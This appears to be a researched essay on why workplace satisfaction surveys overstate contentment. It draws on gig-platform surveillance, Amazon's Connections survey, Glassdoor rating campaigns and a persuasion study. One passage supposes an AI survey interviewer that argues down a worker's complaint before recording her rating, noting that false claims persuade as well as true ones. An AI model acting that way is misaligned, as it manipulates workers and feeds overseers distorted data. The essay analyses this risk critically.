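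Adhvaryu and colleagues analysed 1,871 workers from 12 factory units who had answered questions about their pay expectations in May 2016. After a disappointing pay rise in June, the firm, Shahi, invited about half of them to a second survey on their job, wages and supervisor. Outside interviewers told them that their answers were confidential, that they had been picked at random and that Shahi wanted to know how satisfied its workers were. Over the following months, those invited were about 20% less likely to quit than the others. The researchers estimate that Shahi would have had to pay workers another $30 a month to get the same effect, when they earned around $100 to $150.

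The effect was concentrated among workers whose raises fell furthest short of their hopes, and it wasn't significant among those who got what they expected. Management saw no results until the study period was over, so it can't have fixed anything in response to them. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that workers valued being able to speak, hoped for improvements later, or credited the survey with changes that would have happened anyway.

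The 20% figure is somewhat uncertain. By the end of November, about 18% of all workers had quit, and the gap between the two groups was about 2 percentage points, a relative difference nearer a tenth than a fifth. The larger estimate comes from a model that adjusts for workers' characteristics. Without those adjustments, the average effect is slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The result for the most disappointed workers holds up better, with or without the adjustments.

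If the effect is real, it makes it harder to use turnover to check survey scores. A board that sees satisfaction rising and resignations falling might conclude that the jobs have improved, when the company has only started asking workers about them. The effect could also explain part of the fall in turnover at the Chinese carmaker among the teams that rated their managers.

If a survey made dissatisfied workers less likely to leave, it would also make the next survey's results look worse. In the hypothetical company, 30% of the 400 dissatisfied workers left during the year, so 280 remained. If a survey cut that rate by a fifth, to 24%, 304 would remain. With 540 satisfied workers still there, the satisfaction rate among those who remained would be 64.0% instead of 65.9%.

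It's unclear how long a company could keep workers by asking for their views and then doing nothing. Camille Lloyd of the polling firm Gallup told Federal News Network that surveying workers with no real intention of acting on the results is likely to do more harm than good. At Shahi the benefit lasted at least five months without any action, but that was after a single survey. Workers who have filled in several surveys and seen no change may be less hopeful.

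### When the interviewer can argue

Companies already try to change workers' opinions through the apps that manage them. In 2020 Uber sent its California drivers in-app messages urging them to vote for Proposition 22, a measure to keep treating them as independent contractors. A group of drivers sued, claiming that the messages were political coercion and that they feared retaliation if they didn't signal support, Courthouse News reported. Days before the vote, a judge refused to intervene. He said that the drivers had sued too late and hadn't shown that the campaign was harming them, and that stopping it would violate Uber's right to free speech, according to Courthouse News and Bloomberg Law's *Uber Drivers Fail to Block ‘Pressure’ to Back Ballot Measure* (2020).

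The messages weaken one piece of evidence from the dispute over Uber's surveys, the agreement between two polls of drivers that both found support for the measure. If the pollsters asked after the campaign began in August, the drivers in both samples had probably been getting the same messages. The ruling doesn't show whether the messages changed anyone's mind, but the agreement between the polls can't rule out that they influenced both results.

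Uber's messages didn't depend on what a driver said back, but an AI that surveys workers by chat can respond to a complaint before recording an opinion. When the warehouse picker objects to her split shifts, the AI could ask what happened, or it could explain that split shifts protect everyone's hours and then ask how satisfied she is overall.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such a conversation can shift people's opinions. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans, including elite competitive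 debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. An interviewer that correctly explains a late payment may leave a worker better informed, but the change in her score would look the same if the explanation were wrong.

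These results don't carry over directly to workplaces, so we shouldn't expect 48% of dissatisfied workers to change their answers. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, whereas a company might tell its interviewer only to ask questions. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger. A worker knows her own shifts much better than most people know a policy, and the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. She may also distrust her employer's system, or agree with it out of caution. Few people will spend 14 minutes on a staff survey.

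But a much weaker effect would still matter. If 12% of the 140 dissatisfied respondents changed their answers, which is a quarter of the rate in the experiment, the score would rise from 75.5% to 78.5% without any bonus.

The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9. A survey taken at the end of the chat would still record all 12.9 points, so the board would be reading about a level of satisfaction that had mostly gone by its next annual review.

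The experiment's design suggests a partial remedy, which is to record a rating before the conversation starts and report that one. The chat could then collect reasons and details, where an AI interviewer may be useful, and a large gap between the ratings before and after would be a warning that the interviewer was influencing the worker. But this works only if the interviewer has had no earlier chance to persuade. An AI manager that messages workers every day about their shifts could persuade them long before the survey opens, and the first rating would already include the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

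## Fear of losing work on gig platforms

After the bonus, the hypothetical company has 446 satisfied and 126 dissatisfied answers. Suppose half of the dissatisfied respondents (63) tick "satisfied" to be safe, because they know the system running the survey also assigns next week's shifts. The company then reports that 509 of its 572 respondents (89.0%) are satisfied, when the true figure for the whole workforce is 60%. Missing workers account for 15.5 points of the 29-point gap, the bonus for about 2.5 and caution for the other 11.

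Cautious workers can also have this effect by skipping the survey instead of lying, and in neither case has the system punished anyone. If the same 63 people had skipped it, 446 of the remaining 509 answers, or 87.6%, would have been favourable.

### Allocation of work as a penalty

A gig worker who depends on a management system to offer her jobs, shifts or tasks may keep her criticism to herself if she believes that someone could trace it to her, that the system could cut her work, and that she couldn't tell such a cut from an ordinary bad week. These beliefs can silence her even if they are false. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of whistle-blowing, the agent at least has to threaten the monitor, but a gig worker can see the danger without being threatened.

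On American gig platforms, all three beliefs would be reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven platforms, using company documents and interviews with 95 workers in 13 states. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, records its shoppers' calls, texts, emails and in-app messages to the company. Amazon Flex, which pays drivers to deliver parcels in their own cars, collects all their communications with Amazon staff, including calls to support. DoorDash, a food delivery company, logs every page couriers visit in its app and every link they click. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that it uses its records to investigate incidents and has policies for deleting them. This monitoring gives couriers good reason to doubt that a survey sent through the same app is anonymous, though it doesn't show that any platform uses complaints to decide who gets work.

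Platforms can also cut someone's work without suspending her. Shipt offers its most lucrative orders to the shoppers with the highest customer ratings. DoorDash has piloted a scheme that gives priority for the best-paid deliveries to couriers who, among other things, accept at least 70% of offers and keep a customer rating of 4.7 out of 5. Uber takes into account how likely a driver is to accept a trip. Under rules like these, a worker can lose income just by dropping in priority. *Resilience through resistance*, by Williams and Rani of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, also describes drivers getting fewer rides as they approach a bonus target. A driver who has had fewer rides just before a bonus may find it easy to believe that the same could happen after a complaint.

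Earnings on these platforms vary so much that a small cut would be hard to notice. Alejandro G., a driver in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that he sometimes made $300 a day with Uber and sometimes $70. Mary A., who shops for the grocery company Instacart, usually worked 10 to 12 hours to earn $100 a day, but in some weeks she averaged only $70 for the same hours.

A rough calculation shows how well this variation could hide a penalty. Suppose a worker earns $500 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and that one week's luck doesn't affect the next. After she criticises the system, it cuts her work by 10%, or $50 a week. If she compares her average earnings over n weeks before the cut with her average over n weeks after it, the standard error of the difference is

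$100 × √(2 ÷ n)

The usual threshold for statistical significance is about twice the standard error, and for a $50 fall to reach it, n must be about 31. She would need seven months of records from before the cut and seven from after it, and most people would have given up or found another job by then.

The same variation can lead workers to believe the system has punished them when it hasn't. If weekly earnings follow a normal distribution, a worker will earn at least a fifth less than usual in about 16% of weeks. If all 126 dissatisfied respondents had answered honestly and the system had ignored their answers, about 20 of them would still have had a week that bad immediately after the survey. Some would have concluded that they were being punished for their answers and told their colleagues, who might be more guarded in the next survey.

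Penalties that are hard to recognise are also hard to prove, which removes a restraint on the company. A worker who could prove that the system had cut her shifts to punish her could take the evidence to a regulator, a court or a newspaper, and the company would have to weigh that risk. The difficulty also affects an honest company, because its workers can't check its promise not to retaliate.

She also has little to gain from speaking up. One honest answer among 572 changes the company's score by less than 0.2 percentage points, while a 10% cut lasting a month would cost her $200. Even a small suspicion could be enough to make her tick "satisfied", especially if she has no other income. (The formal model of this decision comes later, with the survey designs that try to change it.)

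### Fear of unfair ratings

Several surveys have found widespread fear among gig workers. They mostly measured fear of customers, so they are weak evidence that workers are afraid to criticise the platforms.

The University of Bristol's *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat* reports that seven in ten freelancers worried about clients giving unfair feedback that would harm their future earnings. They worked remotely through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, on jobs ranging from data entry to website design. The detailed figures are slightly lower. Among 436 British workers, 67% agreed that this "reputational insecurity" was widespread, as did 62% of 430 workers elsewhere in Europe, or about 65% overall. In interviews, some freelancers said they had revised work for free, or cancelled the contract and given the work away, to avoid a bad rating.

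About two-thirds of people who deliver food or drive passengers in the United Kingdom may work in fear of unfair feedback, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's short summary of a survey led by the University of Cambridge. The summary also mentions anxiety about sudden changes to working hours, but it gives no sample size.

These fears have a basis. Elizabeth S., a Shipt shopper in Michigan, told Human Rights Watch that her offers fell sharply after two customers gave her four stars out of five. She usually earned $200 on Sundays and $250 on Mondays. On the Sunday after the ratings she made less than $150, and on the Monday she was struggling to reach $150. Shipt averages a shopper's last 50 ratings. If her other 48 were perfect, the two four-star ratings would have lowered her average from 5 to 4.96, or by less if Shipt left out the lowest rating, as it says it does.

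She may just have had two slow days. Her account is more credible because other Shipt shoppers described similar falls, and because the Los Angeles Times and ABC News found that as few as two low ratings could cost Instacart shoppers hundreds of dollars. Instacart relaxed its rule in May 2022 and gave priority to any shopper rated 4.7 or above. But Elizabeth S. couldn't have proved from two days' earnings that the ratings caused the fall. A worker who suspected a hidden penalty for a complaint would have less evidence, because Elizabeth S. at least knew about the ratings.

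In June 2020, Holtz, Scult and Suri offered freelancers on Upwork a choice between a cash bonus and a positive review (*How Much Do Platform Workers Value Reviews?*, 2022). The median freelancer valued one positive review at about $49. Less experienced freelancers valued it more, presumably because one review makes a bigger difference to someone who has only a few. When explaining their choice, many participants mentioned how the site's algorithms use reputation.

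A review takes little effort to write, so anyone who can give or withhold one has an easy way to reward or punish freelancers. Newcomers may be the easiest to silence, and they are also the most likely to notice problems that experienced workers have stopped complaining about. The $49 figure is the value of a client's praise on one site in one month of the pandemic, so it doesn't measure what a courier would give up to criticise the company that assigns her deliveries.

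These studies suggest that workers expect their ratings to affect how much work they get, and that many find the process unpredictable, but they don't show that workers expect to lose jobs for complaining. Fear of ratings may not stop workers from criticising a platform, since the customers who rate a courier don't know how the courier answered a staff survey.

### Fear of unexplained deactivation

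Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023 and found that 65 were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. Only about one in ten was not fearful at all. Platforms had already deactivated 40 of the 127 at least once. Human Rights Watch didn't draw a random sample and warns against generalising from it, but deactivation also happens outside Texas. Williams and Rani cite ILO data from 2021 in which 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers on app-based platforms had been deactivated.

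Nearly half of the 40 said the company eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. That means about 15% of everyone surveyed had lost access to work over something the company later decided they hadn't done. A third of the 40 received no explanation.

Even a mistaken deactivation that is soon reversed can cost a worker needed income. Favor, a Texas delivery company, deactivated Lucy M. in November 2020 for supposedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to show that she had completed it, and Favor reinstated her a week later. Favor was her only source of income, and she fell behind on her rent.

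A platform that never punished critics could still frighten them if it made mistakes this often. Some workers would criticise it and then, by coincidence, lose their accounts. Without an explanation, neither they nor their colleagues could tell a coincidence from a reprisal. Better explanations and fewer mistakes would therefore help to make surveys more honest, even if nobody had designed them for that purpose. (How well workers can appeal against deactivation is a separate problem, which the section on complaints covers.)

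Deactivation also happens on a particular date, the worker is certain to notice it, and the company loses her labour. A company that wanted to discourage criticism without leaving evidence would do better to offer critics slightly worse jobs. So a low rate of deactivation among critics wouldn't show that they were safe from retaliation.

### Fear of retaliation for complaining or organising

There is much less evidence about fear of retaliation, the fear that matters most for worker surveys. Human Rights Watch argues in *The Gig Trap* that workers without legal protection may avoid organising because they fear retaliation, but it doesn't estimate how many do. The main American law that protects people who organise at work covers only employees, and the platforms classify their drivers and couriers as independent contractors.

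Both of Human Rights Watch's examples concern employees. In 2021 Instacart laid off all ten members of its first and only union, who shopped for customers' orders inside a store. They were among about 2,000 in-store shoppers who lost their jobs in what the company described as part of a change in business strategy. Laying off every union member would be unremarkable if Instacart laid off everyone who did that job at their store, but much more suspicious if it kept their non-union colleagues.

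In the other case, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on organising, filed a complaint against DoorDash in July 2023. It alleged that the company had illegally barred office staff in Arizona from discussing working conditions on their days off, and had fired one of them for trying to organise. DoorDash said the allegations had no merit and were part of a "personally motivated attack". A complaint from the agency is only an accusation. Either case could still frighten couriers who heard about it, particularly since couriers have fewer rights than the staff involved.

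Human Rights Watch has since interviewed dozens of platform workers in other countries for *Algorithms of Exploitation*. Its announcement of that work, *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026), covers nine countries and calls on governments to guarantee the right to organise "without retaliation", but describes no case in which a platform retaliated. It describes a driver in Nairobi, Agnes Mwongera, who got no response from her company when she reported that a passenger had assaulted her. Being ignored can also teach people not to complain, but it needs a different remedy, because the anonymity that would protect a frightened worker would not help one who thinks nobody is listening.

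The most direct accounts of this fear come from a few individuals, such as the driver who feared retribution over Uber's survey, the drivers who sued over its political messages, and Kumar and Narayanan's interviewee who spoke of deactivated critics. These accounts show that the fear exists, but not whether it affects 2% of workers or 50%. The 50% in the hypothetical company is only an assumption.

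Many gig workers do criticise platforms openly. Shipt shoppers staged walkouts in 2020 over protective equipment and pay. In 2021 the leaders of a campaign called #DeclineNow mobilised 26,000 workers on Facebook to turn down low-paying DoorDash orders, according to Human Rights Watch. DoorDash records every order that a courier declines, so those who took part risked lowering their acceptance rates. But people may be braver in a group, and each participant stood to gain if the campaign raised pay, whereas a courier who answers a survey alone has neither advantage.

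Some survey evidence also seems to contradict the idea that algorithmic control silences workers. In *Voice in the algorithmic era*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed questionnaires from 260 food-delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers in China and interviewed 22 workers. Survey respondents who perceived more algorithmic control reported speaking up more (correlation 0.46). On the study's five-point scales, one extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.59 extra points of voice, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and time on the job. Workers' perception that the algorithm was fair statistically accounted for nearly all of this association (0.57 points). Liang and colleagues suggest that clear standards and prompt feedback make an app seem fair, which makes workers more willing to contribute.

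This is a useful warning against assuming that more control always means less speech. But "voice" in the study means constructive suggestions, such as ideas for new policies and procedures. A rider could suggest a fix for the app's maps and still be afraid to say that its penalties are unjust. The questionnaires also can't establish cause and effect, since a worker who likes the platform may rate everything highly. One of the statements used to measure fairness is that the worker has been able to express views about the platform's procedures, so the measures of fairness and voice overlap.

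Another result from the study fits the idea that workers consider how the platform will respond. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.67 extra points of voice among workers who felt the platform valued their advice, but only 0.32 among those who felt it didn't, which was not statistically significant. Job insecurity, which the original model had left out, also came up in the interviews as an influence on speaking up. A better test of whether fear keeps workers quiet would be a questionnaire that asked about criticism and what they expected to happen to them afterwards.

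The platforms have said little about this. Lyft's response to *The Gig Trap*, as quoted in a Human Rights Watch press release (2025), praised the flexibility of app-based work and didn't mention deactivation or retaliation. Amazon met the researchers and sent written clarifications, including that a human is always involved when Amazon Flex terminates a driver. The other five companies did not reply. When Human Rights Watch published its international findings in May 2026, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *HRW report finds exploitative working conditions for gig workers* (2026) listed Uber as not having responded. This silence leaves workers without a public commitment they could hold the companies to, but it isn't evidence of retaliation, since a company may decline to answer an advocacy group for many reasons.

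### What people say in public and in private

One way to measure how much people hold back is to ask them the same question in public and in private. An online labour market did this with its clients, who hire freelancers for remote tasks such as programming and data entry. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) analysed the results. Unlike in a worker survey, the customers were rating the workers.

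At the end of each job, clients gave the freelancer a public score from one to five stars. For a time, the marketplace also asked clients whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other clients. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public.

Many clients were more favourable about freelancers in public than in private. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Of those who said they would probably not, about a third gave a perfect or nearly perfect public score. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public.

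The gap also widened while the marketplace collected both ratings. Average public scores rose slightly and average private scores fell, even though the same clients were rating the same jobs. Anyone who saw only the public scores would have thought that clients were becoming happier. Over a longer period, the share of jobs with a perfect public score grew from 33% to 85%. Some of that growth was genuine, but Filippas and colleagues estimate that more than half of the rise in scores over six years came from clients lowering their standards. Clients who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

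Clients might have given lenient public feedback because they feared retaliation from freelancers, or because they didn't want to hurt someone's career. A change in the marketplace's rules helped to separate these explanations. After ten months, the marketplace began showing future clients each freelancer's average private score, updated in batches so that freelancers usually couldn't work out who had given which score. Fear of retaliation alone shouldn't have made clients less candid after this change, but private scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that clients were trying not to harm the freelancers.

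This result gives reason to doubt that anonymity alone will produce honest worker surveys. Clients rated freelancers leniently even though the freelancers could do little to harm them. Workers have a manager who can cut their income, so they may be lenient out of fear as well as kindness. On the other hand, few couriers are likely to feel sorry for a dispatch algorithm, though they might feel sorry for a human supervisor whose bonus depends on the score, or worry that everyone at the depot could lose their jobs after a bad result. We therefore can't infer the size of the gap among workers from the gap among clients, and anonymity might remove more or less of it.

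The method applies here better than the numbers do. Suppose the hypothetical company's 572 respondents also answered a second survey that they knew the system couldn't see. The 63 cautious workers would tick "dissatisfied" there, and the score would be 78.0% instead of 89.0%. The 11-point difference would measure the effect of caution, but not the effect of the bonus, which changed what people were willing to say in both surveys, or the effect of the workers missing from both. If the respondents didn't believe the second survey was private, the two scores would match, and the board might wrongly conclude that nobody was afraid.

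Upwork also used to collect private ratings but no longer asks clients for them, according to its *How to view and share your feedback from clients*. Only public feedback now counts towards a freelancer's Job Success Score. Clients can still leave the freelancer an optional private note, which doesn't affect the score. Upwork says freelancers and clients found private feedback unclear and confusing. That is a fair complaint, since a hidden rating that affects someone's income is hard to learn from or dispute. But without private ratings to compare with public ones, Upwork has lost a way to find out how far its public ratings had drifted from what clients really thought.

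### Evidence of actual retaliation

Showing that a platform punishes critics would require records of who criticised it and when, and of the work it offered each person before and after. An auditor could see enough of this, but a single worker can't. In the earlier calculation, a worker needed seven months of earnings on each side of a 10% cut to detect it. Suppose an auditor instead compares 100 critics with 100 similar workers who didn't complain, using only the four weeks before the survey and the four weeks after it. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average changes in earnings is about $10 a week, so a $50 cut would stand out. A busy or quiet month wouldn't matter much, because it would affect both groups.

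The auditor would still have to rule out innocent explanations. Dissatisfied workers may get fewer offers because they turn down more jobs, whether or not they complain, so comparing workers with similar acceptance rates would help. Timing can also hide a real penalty. People often complain after a bad run, when earnings tend to recover, so a penalty might only cancel out the recovery and leave the critic's earnings flat. Using several months of earlier records as the baseline would reduce this problem.

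Inspecting the software might show whether it penalises workers who complain, if complaints are one of the inputs to its decisions. If they aren't, the system can still penalise critics through other data that happen to identify them, such as how often they contact support. An AI manager that read workers' messages and also assigned their shifts would be even harder to inspect, because there might be no separate input for complaints.

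An experiment would give a clearer answer. For a month, the company could hide a random half of the critical answers from the allocation system and the company's managers, and let them see the other half. Because the split is random, the two groups of critics should have similar acceptance rates and similar luck. If the visible critics then got less work than the hidden ones, by more than chance could explain, it would be because the system or the managers had seen their answers. A company that was punishing critics would be unlikely to volunteer for this, so a regulator might have to require it.

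The experiment would work even in the hypothetical company, where only 63 critics answer honestly. With about 31 in each group, and four weeks of earnings before and after, a $50 cut would be nearly three times the standard error. But those 63 are probably the workers with the least to fear, such as people who have another job or are planning to leave. If the experiment found no difference, the regulator would know that the system had not noticeably cut the work of the critics who spoke up. The other 63 critics would still have ticked "satisfied", so the score would still be 89.0%.

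## Why managers inside firms inflate feedback scores

The hypothetical company now reports that 89.0% of respondents are satisfied, and nobody has yet asked a worker to change an answer. Suppose it offers its warehouse manager a bonus if the next score reaches 90%. If the same 572 people respond, 515 of them must tick "satisfied", six more than last time. The manager could try to win over six people with better rotas, which might take months and need approval from head office. Or he could pressure workers by mentioning at a team meeting that the survey affects his bonus and that he is about to decide who gets the Christmas shifts.

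A satisfaction score is meant to inform the board, but tying a manager's bonus to it turns it into a target. Many targets are hard to reach by pressuring people. A sales manager who is behind for the month, for example, can't order customers to buy. But the workers who supply a satisfaction score depend on the manager being rated, so pressuring them for higher scores is often easier than managing better.

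### How large a bonus does harm

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of staff output. Part of their answer is that incentive pay affects which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work. If a firm pays for the results it can measure, staff will take time away from work it can't measure.

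A small example shows how this applies to feedback. Suppose a manager has ten free hours before the next survey, and the satisfaction score at his depot is 60%. He can spend each hour in one of three ways:

- pushing workers to produce more, which earns him $40 through his production bonus
- fixing the rotas, which earns him $30 because fewer people quit, and makes another 1% of the workers satisfied
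- coaching workers on how to answer, which adds two points to the score and changes nothing else

The company then adds a bonus for each point on the score. An hour of his time is now worth:

| Bonus per point | Pushing production | Fixing rotas | Coaching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $30 | $0 |
| $20 | $40 | $50 | $40 |
| $40 | $40 | $70 | $80 |

With no bonus for satisfaction scores, the manager pushes production. At $20 a point he fixes the rotas, and both true and reported satisfaction rise to 70%. At $40 a point he coaches workers to report higher satisfaction, so reported satisfaction rises to 80% while true satisfaction stays at 60%. The company then pays him $800 in score bonuses instead of $200, and its workers are no better off than with no bonus. In this example, only a bonus between $10 and $30 a point leads him to fix the rotas.

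The company could also make coaching less effective by having workers answer in private. If an hour of coaching then added only half a point, fixing the rotas would earn the manager more than coaching, whatever the size of the bonus. But the manager may be unable to fix what workers dislike, such as pay that head office sets. He would then have to choose between production and coaching, and any bonus above $20 would lead him to coach.

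Real managers care about more than money, and some would refuse to bully their staff for any amount of it. But besides earning a manager a bonus, a high score may improve their chances of promotion, and the company may want a good figure to show the public.

### Amazon's Connections survey

Amazon's daily staff survey, Connections, has all of these features. According to Entrepreneur, it began in Amazon's warehouses in 2014 and reached its offices the following year. Amazon sends each employee one question a day, on a computer, a workstation or a handheld scanner. The questions range from the employee's manager to the cleanliness of the toilets. Recode (2021) reports that the question appears before the employee can start work, though Amazon's *Employee Engagement* page says employees can choose not to answer.

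Amazon warehouse workers answer Connections on the same devices that measure their work. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 of these workers and spent two years studying their online communities. Workers log in to a scanner or workstation with their badge, and the system calculates how many items they handle per hour. Those who fall behind risk discipline or dismissal. The paper doesn't discuss Connections, but workers who answer on a device that tracks them by name have some reason to doubt that their answers are anonymous.

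Amazon calls the answers confidential, which promises less than anonymity. According to Entrepreneur, the team running Connections in 2015 could see who gave each answer and might contact employees to discuss it, although its reports contained only aggregated data. In *Amazon often says its employees are satisfied* (Del Rey, 2024), an Amazon spokesperson says managers see their team's combined results only if the team has at least four employees. Nobody in management sees the results of smaller teams.

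A threshold of four gives limited protection. If all four members of a team give a bad answer, the manager knows what each of them thinks. A manager can also identify people by comparing periods. If a team of five has one critic, its result is usually 80% favourable, but in a week when she is on holiday, the result from the other four is 100%. Amazon lets managers view results by the week, so a manager who noticed the change could guess who the critic was without seeing individual answers.

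All six Amazon employees and managers interviewed by Recode said staff commonly worried that their answers would not stay anonymous. A former employee who knew the programme well said that people could once work out who had said what, depending on the size of the team, and that some employees eventually decided not to be honest. Several interviewees knew of managers who coached their staff on how to answer. One warehouse manager said colleagues did this because the score is "a performance metric that will be referenced during reviews".

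Three years later, Del Rey heard similar accounts. One employee said of a manager with low scores that "she regularly bullies us to give better scores". Others said their managers stressed that negative feedback could damage the managers' own standing. Some employees also said they held back criticism because they liked their manager and didn't want the company to penalise her for problems she couldn't control.

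A warehouse manager and an employee told Recode that workers often choose the answer at the top of the list, which is usually the most positive one, just to get on with their day. This inflates some scores without any action by managers, and better anonymity wouldn't prevent it. Shuffling the order of the answers would help.

Amazon has used the results to answer its critics. In April 2021, shortly after workers at an Alabama warehouse voted against forming a union, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, published his last letter to shareholders as chief executive. In it, he disputed reports that the company treats its workers like robots and wrote that 94% of warehouse employees surveyed would recommend Amazon to a friend as a place to work. Fortune (2021) called this part of the letter his most direct defence yet of how Amazon treats its warehouse workers. In 2024 the company cited survey results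 again, in response to a Fortune article about the problems of its customer service staff.

Amazon rejects most of the criticism. Its policy forbids managers from telling staff how to answer or asking how they answered. It argues that daily questions let managers fix problems without waiting for an annual survey, and that repeating the same questions reveals trends. Its spokesperson told Del Rey that the vast majority of employees find the tool useful and that the anecdotes don't reflect most people's experience. The warehouse manager who described coaching to Recode partly agrees. He had encouraged his own team to be honest, and found their scores pretty accurate and useful.

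These accounts are anecdotes from a self-selected few in a workforce of about 1.5 million, and none of the people who talked to reporters could say what share of the answers is false. We can still calculate how much dishonesty would substantially change the 94% who said they would recommend Amazon. If only half of the workers who wouldn't recommend it admitted this, the true figure was 88%. If only a quarter did, it was 76%. The true figure was below 50% only if fewer than one in eight of them answered honestly. Quick tapping has a smaller effect. Even if a third of workers chose the top answer without reading the question, 91% of the rest answered favourably.

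So most warehouse employees probably would have recommended Amazon, but the 94% is probably too high by an unknown amount. It also leaves out everyone who had already quit. The scores of individual teams deserve more suspicion, because in a team of ten, one frightened worker can change the result by ten percentage points, and the manager who reads the result has a reason to frighten her.

### Reviews on Glassdoor

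Job-seekers read Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars, so the whole company has an interest in its score. The Wall Street Journal analysed millions of these reviews in 2019. According to Fortune (2019), it looked for sudden spikes in the ratings of 8,500 companies that each had at least 100 reviews. LAist's *Not as transparent as advertised* reported that more than 400 companies, including SpaceX, Slack and LinkedIn, had an unusually large jump in positive reviews in a single month.

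The clearest case was Guaranteed Rate, a mortgage lender. Slashdot's *How Companies Secretly Boost Their Glassdoor Ratings* quotes the Journal's article, which says the company was rated 2.6 stars before its chief executive told his team to enlist employees likely to post positive reviews. Hundreds of five-star ratings followed within two months, and the company's rating rose to 4.1. Newman's *Skewing Glassdoor Reviews* gives a lower starting rating of 2.1 and quotes an email that asked staff for "a strong five-star rating". If Glassdoor's score were a simple average, raising it from 2.6 to 4.1 would take five new five-star reviews for every three existing reviews. Collecting even that many reviews is far less work than making the company a much better employer.

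Nobody has comparable evidence about most of the other 400 companies. Some may have simply reminded their staff about Glassdoor, and reminding everyone could make the score more representative. The share of five-star reviews has also grown across the whole site since the start of 2013, when it was 17%, according to BenefitsPRO (2019). Employers' campaigns could explain part of this growth, but so could a better job market.

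Glassdoor asks people who want to keep reading to post a review of their own, which brings in workers who might not otherwise have written one. Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?* describes a study of more than 188,000 reviews from 2013 to 2016. People who wrote without this prompt were one percentage point more likely to give one star and four points more likely to give five. The study can't show how many of these five-star reviewers had been asked to post by their employer.

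Workers with something bad to report also reveal less about themselves. *What's the Inside Scoop?* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2020) found that reviewers were more likely to hide their job title or location when their review was negative, when they still worked for the company, or when the company was small. The link between negative reviews and hidden details was stronger where the risk of retaliation was greater. It also held when comparing reviews by the same person, so it isn't only because some people are more secretive than others.

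This looks like fear of retaliation, though the reviews don't record anyone's reasons. Job-seekers also rated reviews without these details as less helpful, so a company that frightens its critics can benefit even if they still post. Other workers can act on a warning that "the night shift in Leeds is dangerously understaffed", but "understaffed" from an unidentified reviewer is easy to ignore.

### Leniency in exchange for good ratings

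A manager can also get good ratings by doing workers favours. He might overlook lateness, approve overtime or give everyone a generous performance review, hoping they'll rate him generously in return. This is more pleasant for workers than pressure, and nobody has to mention a deal. It costs him little, because the company pays for the overtime and for any undeserved bonuses that follow from the reviews.

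There is little direct evidence that managers get anything in return for lenient ratings. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, studied a Scandinavian service company and found that supervisors varied widely in how they rated workers of similar quality. This shows that managers have room to be lenient, but not that they gain from it. Some may just be kinder or worse at judging people.

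The Chinese carmaker's trial provides an indirect test of whether managers reward workers for good ratings. Managers there raise and lower each worker's performance score, which affects the worker's bonus. If they had been raising scores in exchange for good ratings, scores and bonuses should have risen in the teams that rated their managers. Cai and Wang found no significant change in either. Managers don't seem to have traded points or money for ratings, though they may have offered favours that these records don't show, such as easier tasks.

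### Why the ratings worked at the Chinese carmaker

The trial's other results show little sign that managers gamed the ratings, and good evidence that they managed better. Workers who rated their managers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to quit. Of all workers in the sample, 10.7% left between the first survey and the last. The firm's own performance index for their teams rose by about 2.3%. Individual workers who stayed were no more productive, so Cai and Wang attribute the gain to lower turnover. New workers perform poorly at first and need training. Workers also reported that their managers encouraged them more and criticised them less.

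Workers might have stayed simply because someone had asked for their opinion, as seems to have happened at Shahi Exports in India. To check this, Cai and Wang asked managers and workers, about three months after the ratings ended, whether they remembered the ratings. Teams whose managers remembered scored about five points higher on the performance index. Whether the workers remembered made no significant difference. Cai and Wang conclude that the managers' behaviour mattered more than the workers' chance to speak. This is suggestive, but managers weren't randomly assigned to remember the ratings, and better managers may pay more attention to feedback.

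The ratings were unusually hard to influence. Workers filled in anonymous paper cards at the end of a team meeting, with the manager out of the room. Researchers collected the cards and sent digitised results to the human resources department, and nobody at the firm saw the originals. A manager could still have coached workers beforehand, but had no way to check whether it had worked.

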